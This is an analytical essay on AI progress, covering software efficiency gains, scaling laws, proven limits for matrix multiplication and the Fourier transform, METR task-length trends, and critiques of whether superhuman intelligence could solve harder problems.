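The first human-level system would be the first version that worked, so its developers would have had little time to refine it. Refinement can make training much cheaper, as it did for GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning the code and 8 to better data. By these figures, software improvements alone made it 100 times cheaper to train a model to the same ability, which means efficiency nearly doubled every year.

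Human learning suggests that a much larger gain is possible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers and took 10²⁸ operations to train. They estimate that a person learns with about 10,000 times less computation, so matching the brain would make training about 10,000 times more efficient. They then add guesses for how far better data and learning methods could take training beyond the brain's efficiency, which brings the total gain to between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times.

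At the 2024 estimate of a threefold improvement per year, gains of that size would take 13 to 34 years. A software feedback loop could bring them sooner. But Davidson and Houlden admit that there is little evidence for the upper part of the range. Even the comparison with the brain depends on a rough estimate of how much computation a brain does.

Software is also unusually easy to experiment on. A developer can copy a model, change one thing, give both versions the same test and keep the better one, whereas an animal breeder has to wait a generation to test a change. Many past improvements in training data came from this kind of trial and error, and an AI that could do a programmer's work could run such trials day and night.

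### Where past gains came from

Critics can reply that the easiest improvements are already in use. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer itself and the correction of the balance between model size and data. Byrnes claims no expertise in the subject, but Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they removed recent improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

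The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of all the changes since the LSTM gives a predicted gain of 21.7-fold, but a model that combined them all gained only 7.9-fold. A forecaster who multiplies published improvements together will overestimate the total.

Better data has contributed more to efficiency than better model design, at least in small models. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data brought a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold from better designs. Much of the work on design went into keeping very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a test on small models can't show. Most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same scrape of the web, and developers can improve a fixed stock of data only so far by filtering it. Experts and AI models can produce new data, but Patel and Han did not test how much it helps.

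Gains from data may also be narrower than gains from design. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of machine-generated mathematics and code, with Meta's older Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that, so the comparison counts as pure progress. The progress in mathematics and code is real, but a developer who wanted a model to be good at something else would have to find data for that as well.

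### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements become more valuable as a developer's compute grows. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with an old design and C^(−b) with a new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. To match the new design, the old one needs C^(b/a − 1) times as much compute. If a is 0.08 and b is 0.1, this multiple grows tenfold whenever C grows 10,000-fold, even without any further inventions.

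Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and Transformers with up to 29 million weights. The LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, about the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

- about 352-fold from the switch to Transformers;
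- 3.7-fold from correcting the balance between model size and data;
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted.

The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. A developer who used a small computer throughout would have gained perhaps a factor of 20.

The 2024 Epoch estimate allowed for such changes and found them negligible, but it relied on published models. Gundlach and colleagues tested the designs directly, which is better evidence that the effect exists. Its size is less certain because the curves extend to about 100,000 times the compute used in the experiments, according to Epoch AI. Scale also doesn't explain why models kept improving during 2025, when training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause.

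If much past progress came from running a few good designs on ever larger computers, progress would slow once the computers stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only as far as the available training compute allows. A human-level AI could then design a much better successor but might have to wait for more chips to train it. A design that helped as much at today's scale as at larger ones would avoid the wait, but the small changes tested so far add up to less than a tenfold efficiency gain.

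### The cost of finding improvements

Testing an idea on a small model takes little compute but can be misleading. In 2020, OpenAI researchers derived a formula for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. They used models that were too small, and the formula favoured models that were too large for their data. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022, after training hundreds of models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that nobody pursues some designs because they look worse in small tests, even though they would win in large ones.

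A full-scale test avoids both errors but takes as long as training a model. A developer whose largest run occupies the whole cluster for three months can do four full-scale tests a year. It could do 4,000 tests at a thousandth of the scale, but would have less reason to trust the results. Faster thinking would help the developer choose which ideas to test, but wouldn't reduce the compute each test needs.

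The code that trains a model is short and readable, and engineers can improve it as they would any other program. Anyone with the file can also change any of K2.6's trillion weights, but nobody knows which ones to change to make it better at physics. In practice, developers mostly change weights by training the model further, which requires data and compute. Rounding all the weights to four bits is useful partly because it doesn't require much understanding of them. The advantages that Sotala listed for minds that are easy to modify apply only partly to this kind of AI.

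### Two operations with a proven minimum

Most of the work in training and running a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can apply his method to a large matrix by dividing it into four blocks, each block into four more, and so on. This saves an eighth of the multiplications at every level, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.807. For n = 1,024, it cuts the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* (2026).

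Researchers spent the next five decades lowering the exponent further. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that brings the exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4 (2.25). On 24 November, the company proved that no method can bring it below 9/4. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has confirmed this for methods that use no division.

| Method | Exponent | Operations for n = 10,000, ignoring constants |
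|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

Many researchers had expected the exponent to reach 2, which would have meant 100 million operations, one for each number in the answer. The November proof starts from networks that check lists for repeated entries. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that a lower exponent would allow many of these networks to be compressed into one. The compressed network would be smaller than the minimum size already proved for the task, so the lower exponent is impossible.

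OpenAI also proved a minimum number of operations for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and Lean has checked that proof too. The result applies to the usual linear-circuit model, where a program may only add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants. For a signal with n points, the standard fast method takes about n log n operations. The minimum is about n√(log n), and a new method reaches it. With n = 10,000 and base-2 logarithms, and again ignoring constant factors, the new method reduces 133,000 operations to about 36,000, a 3.6-fold saving. Even for a signal with a trillion points, the saving would be only 6.3-fold.

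These counts ignore constants, which can make a method useless in practice. The full cost is n raised to the exponent, multiplied by a constant that can be any size. If the constant were 1,000 for a method with exponent 2.25, that method would match the school method's n³ only at n = 10,000. If it were a million, they would match at n = 100 million. A matrix that size has 10,000 times as many entries as K2.6 has weights, while the matrices in current models are mostly thousands or tens of thousands of numbers wide. After the October result, Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, noted that nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice. Chips also spend time fetching numbers from memory, and the school method divides neatly into blocks that fit in fast memory. Software for AI chips still mostly uses the school method, 57 years after Strassen.

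The lower bound has a known constant, so it can be calculated for matrices of ordinary size. Any method needs at least ½n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For n = 10,000 that is about 500 million, so the school method uses at most 2,000 times the minimum.

The bound applies only to methods that give the exact product of any two matrices. A language model can tolerate rounding errors, a mixture of experts skips most of its multiplications, and a distilled model has smaller matrices. Nobody has proved a minimum amount of compute for a given level of ability, so Davidson and Houlden had to guess how far software could improve.

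## Giving one model more compute

A developer can give a single model more compute instead of improving the software, either by training a larger model on more data or by letting a trained model think longer before it answers. Both usually improve results, and a gain that lowers prediction error only slightly can greatly increase the length of tasks the model can finish.

### Scaling laws for training

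In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers score it by its loss, which is −ln(p) averaged over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 6 means this probability was typically about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20.

In 2020, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported that the loss L falls as a power of the training compute C:

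L ∝ C^(−0.05).

To halve the loss, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million. It takes about 2,000 times as much data if data is the only limit, and about 8,000 times as many weights if model size is the only limit. Developers liked the formula because its regularity let them train small models and estimate the loss of a far larger one before paying for it.

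The DeepMind researchers who corrected OpenAI's balance between model size and data in 2022 also fitted a different curve:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant, 1.69, is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because most texts could continue in several ways. Only the other two terms can shrink. If a developer raises N and D together in the best proportion, the avoidable loss falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

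### Ord's criticism

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that these laws show predictable but very poor scaling. He defines accuracy as 1/L, so compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above three in problems they consider tractable. GPT-3 used about 70 times the training compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times that of GPT-3. By the 2020 formula, each step would cut the loss by only about a fifth. Users noticed a clear improvement both times, which Ord says anyone who pays 70 times as much should expect. He thinks progress was fast because companies had so much room to raise their spending.

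Ord's definition of accuracy makes the returns look especially low. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, accuracy doubles by that definition, but the model gives the right token 20 times the probability. A 20-fold gain from a million times the compute corresponds to an exponent of about 0.2 rather than 0.05. DeepMind's curve flattens as compute grows, which Ord counts as even worse scaling, but much of that flattening comes from the loss that no model could avoid.

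Ord's point about cost still holds despite both objections, because a company that can't keep multiplying its compute will see progress slow. He does not conclude that the spending was foolish, and he allows that a model's financial value may rise much faster than its accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, where the returns follow different curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study from Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure them. Scores rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off below a ceiling. On a simple curve of this type, if some amount of compute produces half of the possible gain, ten times as much produces 91% and a hundred times as much produces 99%. A larger model had a higher ceiling, so a developer near the top of the curve could still make progress by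 starting again with a bigger one.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) instead fits a power law, which has no such ceiling, to models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights trained on mathematics. Here too, larger models learned more from the same compute. The two kinds of curve can look alike over a limited range, because the remaining distance to a ceiling may also shrink as a power of compute. But they predict different things about whether one model could approach perfect scores with enough training.

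Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand while it made up little of the total cost of training. If a developer spends 1% as much on it as on the first stage of training, raising that to 10% adds only about 9% to the total bill. Once the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning multiplies the bill by 5.5. For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of the task lengths that AI agents can handle, predicts that the recent rapid growth in those lengths will slow in 2026 or 2027.

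The method also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A comment in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* concludes from this that test scores now overstate progress on skills that developers neither test nor train.

### Longer thinking

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI published a chart of the scores its first such model, o1, got on competition problems for strong high-school students. Each tenfold increase in thinking added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score, and so did each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord compares these logarithmic returns to brute-force search, in which a program tries every possible solution and each small gain multiplies the work.

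A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for the model's thinking each time it answers a question. If the 228,000 instances in the worked example thought ten times longer about each task, together they would finish a tenth as many tasks in the same time.

Ord's most extreme example is a preview of o3, the successor to o1. It solved about 80% of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with about 20% for o1, but OpenAI let it use roughly a thousand times as much compute. For each puzzle, o3 made 1,024 separate attempts of about 50 pages each and gave the most common answer. This cost more than $1,000 a puzzle, and Ord thought a person could have solved one for less than $5. The 60-point gain is 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the result didn't show that o3 used compute more efficiently than o1, though it did give an early view of what cheaper models might do later.

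### How small errors add up

Slow gains in accuracy can still produce large gains in ability, because a long task gives a model many chances to fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task that fails at the first mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then t steps all succeed with probability p^t. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is

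H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length for 80% success.

| Success rate on each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete tasks about 100 times longer at the same success rate. The improvement would barely show up on a test of single steps.

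This arithmetic works as a reply to Ord only if extra compute reduces mistakes on real tasks much faster than it reduces the loss. The length rises tenfold from one row to the next because the error rate falls tenfold, and achieving that fall takes more compute. If errors fell only as fast as the loss does in the 2020 formula, a tenfold cut would take 10^20 times the compute.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which took no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models, which had four billion weights, did the first step almost perfectly, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The gains from size did not appear to diminish, though no model family had more than four sizes, which is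 too few for a scaling law.

In the same experiment, the formula failed because the error rate was not constant. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would reach 69 turns before its success rate fell to half. The best model in this part of the study, the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3, fell below half within 15 turns, and its mistakes became more frequent as it went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect when the record had no errors, but they also did worse when it had some. This is likely because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

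Thinking removed this effect in Qwen3. Versions that reasoned before each answer stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Thinking also let models do many more steps within one answer. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Both would score above 99.8% on single steps, but GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long.

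These returns to thinking are much better than those on o1's chart. A running total requires serial work, and a model that writes down each subtotal can use it in the next step. Taking a majority vote among separate attempts helped only a little. The formula can also be too pessimistic, since it assumes that mistakes are never repaired, whereas a coding agent can run its code, see an error message and try again.

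### Task lengths

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

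METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the later results:

| Model | Release | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
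| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks used until the autumn of 2026 give unreliable results above 16 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview reached in May.

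*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

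The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in the times humans take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

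A steady doubling time for AI time horizons need not mean steady progress, because some doublings are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

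### Failures on real work

A simple explanation for METR's curve is that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Ord has shown that this model can account for the way success declines on longer tasks. The formula is the same as Sinha and colleagues', with minutes in place of steps. It implies that tasks must be about a third as long for an agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, and about a seventieth as long for it to succeed 99% of the time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

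Failures on individual tasks don't look random in this way. METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded all six times on about a third, failed all six times on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, it would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64. Most of its failures were on tasks it could not do at all, where trying again would not have helped.

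OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks:

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents failed at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The October figure for the longer tasks would then be about 21%, well below the 35% OpenAI estimated. Success also varied greatly by type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing code to run models.

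Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, while a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times sooner. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark lengths three to four times longer.

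Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar shortfall at Epoch AI. The two models had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but neither they nor four other models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Benchmarks favour self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. Models are getting better at real work too. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks within seven months.

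### Separating compute from better software

A chart of ability over time can't show how much a developer would gain from compute alone, because software also improves. Ord cites an estimate that training compute grew fourfold a year and better algorithms gave a further threefold gain, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year.

METR's original doubling time of seven months means task length grew about 3.3-fold a year. If compute caused all of this growth, doubling the task length would take little more than twice the compute. If better software is counted too, doubling the task length takes about 4.3 times the effective compute, which gives an exponent of about 0.5. This exponent is ten times the one for loss in the 2020 formula and is the best support for the reply to Ord. The estimate is rough because it assumes that nothing besides compute and software contributed to the growth.

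Several other things also contributed, especially after 2024. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, attribute that year's gains in reasoning largely to new techniques, with little need for larger training runs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits much of the recent gains to tools such as programs that run and check a model's code. Spending on using models has risen too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If part of the gain in task length came from longer thinking or repeated attempts, customers would pay for that extra compute on every task.

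Experts disagree about the latest acceleration for the same reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR saw internal data that Imas and Garicano did not, but before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

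Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each improvement in performance but don't change how steeply that requirement rises. Even if efficiency triples each year, halving the loss again still takes a million times the effective compute. This is probably true of most small algorithmic advances. The Transformer seems to be an exception, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

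### Why the scale matters

The compute needed for a twofold improvement ranges from about four times to a million times, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Approximate returns | Compute for a twofold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, 2020 formula | Exponent 0.05 | A million times |
| Avoidable loss, 2022 formula | Exponent 0.15 | 90 times |
| o1's competition score | Equal points for each tenfold increase | Depends on the starting score |
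| METR's task length | Exponent 0.5, counting software gains as compute | 4.3 times |

Progress is especially hard to measure with test scores because they stop at 100%. Bengio and colleagues report that in about ten months the best scores rose from 5% to 25% on a very hard set of expert questions, and from 75% to 85% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Progress was far greater on the first set if we count correct answers, which increased fivefold, but greater on the second if we count wrong answers, which fell by 40%, compared with 21% on the first.

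Some measures of performance also change more predictably with compute than others. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two game-like environments and tried to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. They predicted a version of the Elo rating used in chess much better than they predicted the average game score. However, a measure that is easy to predict may not be the one users care about.

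Economic value depends on reliability and on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes one. If the attempt fails, the employee does the task. Delegating then takes the employee an average of six hours if the AI succeeds half the time, two hours if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 1.1 hours at 99%. Even 50% success, which Marcus criticises as a low bar, saves four hours here, while going from 90% to 99% saves less than one. If nobody can check the result, going from 90% to 99% matters far more, because it cuts unnoticed failures to a tenth.

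METR has also tried measuring returns in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up. People needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each further 1%. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that even the best agent made more progress than people for the same money only on budgets up to about $3,300.

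## Whether more intelligence solves harder problems

AI agents are completing increasingly long tasks, but some critics doubt that intelligence far above the human level would be worth much. They argue that many problems get harder so quickly with size that a much better mind could solve only slightly larger ones, and that many events depend on details nobody can measure.

### The argument from chess

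In January 2018, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a version of this argument based on computer chess. Chess players measure their strength in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point lead should score about 64% against the weaker player. For more than 30 years, the computing power available to chess programs had grown exponentially and their algorithms had improved at a similar rate, but their Elo ratings had risen only linearly.

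Designing AI might bring the same kind of returns. Let I be a machine's intelligence, and suppose the machine improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = k log I.

If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, then after a long time T its intelligence has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. For example, using base-10 logarithms, a machine that starts at 10 units and initially gains one unit a year needs 55 years to reach 100 units and another 340 to reach 1,000. If it improved in proportion to its intelligence instead, each tenfold increase would take 23 years. Princeton CITP found it very plausible that designing machines is like playing chess, though it did not claim to know this, and concluded that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain why it is not.

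Chess is a poor guide here because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player 400 points ahead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead should score a hundred. If a player's Elo rises steadily, the ratio of their score to a fixed opponent's therefore grows exponentially.

The equation's prediction also depends on the choice of units. Researchers measure algorithmic progress in multiples, so it may be more natural to measure a designer's output as a percentage gain. The left side of the equation is then d(log I)/dt. With the same logarithmic returns on the right, log I grows exponentially, and I grows faster than exponentially. This version is no more reliable as a forecast, since percentage gains may also get harder to find. But the chess data fit it as well as they fit the original, which predicts only slow growth.

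### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through n cities. Every known method that guarantees the shortest route takes, in the worst case, a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. If a problem takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can increase n by only about 20 in the same amount of time.

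Naam, the critic of METR's charts, had earlier applied this reasoning to AI design. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI. The essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better by copying itself.

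Gwern's more important reply is that the theorems apply to guaranteed, exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Programmers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. Go and chess are hard problems in the theory's sense too, yet programs play both far better than any person.

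These examples refute the claim that complexity theory sets a ceiling near human ability, but they don't show that every useful problem is easy to approximate. Cryptographers, for example, look for problems where typical cases are hard and a nearly correct key is useless.

Gwern also argues that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so an AI with faster code or better chips could solve much larger problems than people can. That is true if the work grows slowly with the size of the problem. If it grows as n², a millionfold speed-up allows problems a thousand times larger. But if it grows as 2^n, the same speed-up adds only the 20 cities mentioned above, so the argument fails for the problems that critics had in mind. Gwern's point that an AI could obtain more computers is a good answer to Naam's assumption of fixed computing power, but an AI that needs ever more computers for each gain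 still has diminishing returns.

Gwern also replies that small advantages can decide contests. Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating was about 2882, and the chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. This lead gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in each game. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that plans its routes 1% better than its rivals might take much of their business. This reply succeeds for competition, where the reward depends on being better than someone else, but it is less relevant to how much research an AI could do. A drug has to work in patients, and one that is slightly better than a rival's doesn't cure many more of them.

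### Limits of prediction

Some problems are hard because the world is unpredictable. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews this argument. Weather forecasters start from a limited number of measurements, and any error in them grows as the forecast extends further ahead. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast that starts with error e and becomes useless at error E lasts for

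d × log₂(E/e) days.

If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements twice as accurate extend the forecast by two days, and measurements a hundred times as accurate extend it by about 13 days. These returns are logarithmic, and a more intelligent forecaster cannot avoid them by thinking harder about the same measurements.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them, and hurricane forecasts have since supported that doubt. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which it equates with about a decade of progress in meteorology. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics model, according to preliminary figures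 in Jacobs (2025), *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*. The comparison covered only 13 storms and left out the leading European model.

When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

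Google DeepMind's model improved hurricane forecasts without more detailed measurements. NDTV's *Google DeepMind AI Can Predict Hurricanes Days Earlier Than Current Systems* reports that the model forecasts a storm's strength from lower-resolution data than traditional systems use, and that researchers don't fully understand how. The data must have contained useful information that decades of human work had missed. But the model also benefited from that work. An official at the US National Hurricane Center told AFP that physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models trained, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). He also said that individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next.

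An extra day is valuable to a city that has to evacuate, but it is a modest gain from what may be ten years' worth of progress. We would expect a gain like this if errors grow exponentially and people had not yet reached the limit.

A limit on prediction does not always limit what an AI or its owner can achieve, because changing a situation can sometimes remove the need to predict it. Nobody can reliably predict a coin toss, but a person who wants heads can place the coin heads up. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which drive less skilfully than people but always know where they are if the owner paints lines on the floor.

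### Human and machine forecasters

People become good at prediction only in some fields. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never learn the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein added that practice helps only if the field has stable patterns to learn. They thought long-term political forecasting had almost none.

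Even in politics, though, some people forecast much better than others. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest, asked volunteers questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union by a certain date. Scores ranged from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), and answering 50% every time would score 0.5. In the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Someone who always gave the correct outcome a probability of 65% would score about 0.25, and someone who always gave it 57% would score about 0.37.

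Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Sotala argues that the superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors, since some spent only a few hours a day spread across many questions. If so, tripling the forecasting horizon did not require an exponential increase in thinking. But accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years away.

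In a passage that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to the "irreducible error" in many fields. This is the error that remains because events are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

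Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus offer some evidence. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, AFP reported in October. In a separate comparison between May and August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but 20 points a year earlier.

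A tie is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but bots improving from well below human level to well above it would also tie with people at some point. If people are near the limit, the bots should stay level with them for years. Two seasons with little change in the gap are slight evidence of that, but too few to settle it. Combining the two teams' forecasts would help, because if the combination were clearly more accurate than either team, both must have missed something predictable. Even a lasting tie would not prove that a limit had been reached, since bots trained on human writing might share the professionals' mistakes.

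Bots could also be useful without being more accurate. A company could run the same bot on thousands of questions, which is too many for ten professionals to answer.

### What evolution implies

Another argument for a ceiling near human level is that intelligence helped our ancestors so much that natural selection should have kept enlarging their brains until there was nothing more to gain. Gwern parodies this argument by imagining a worm with 302 neurons that is sure no creature could make good use of a thousand.

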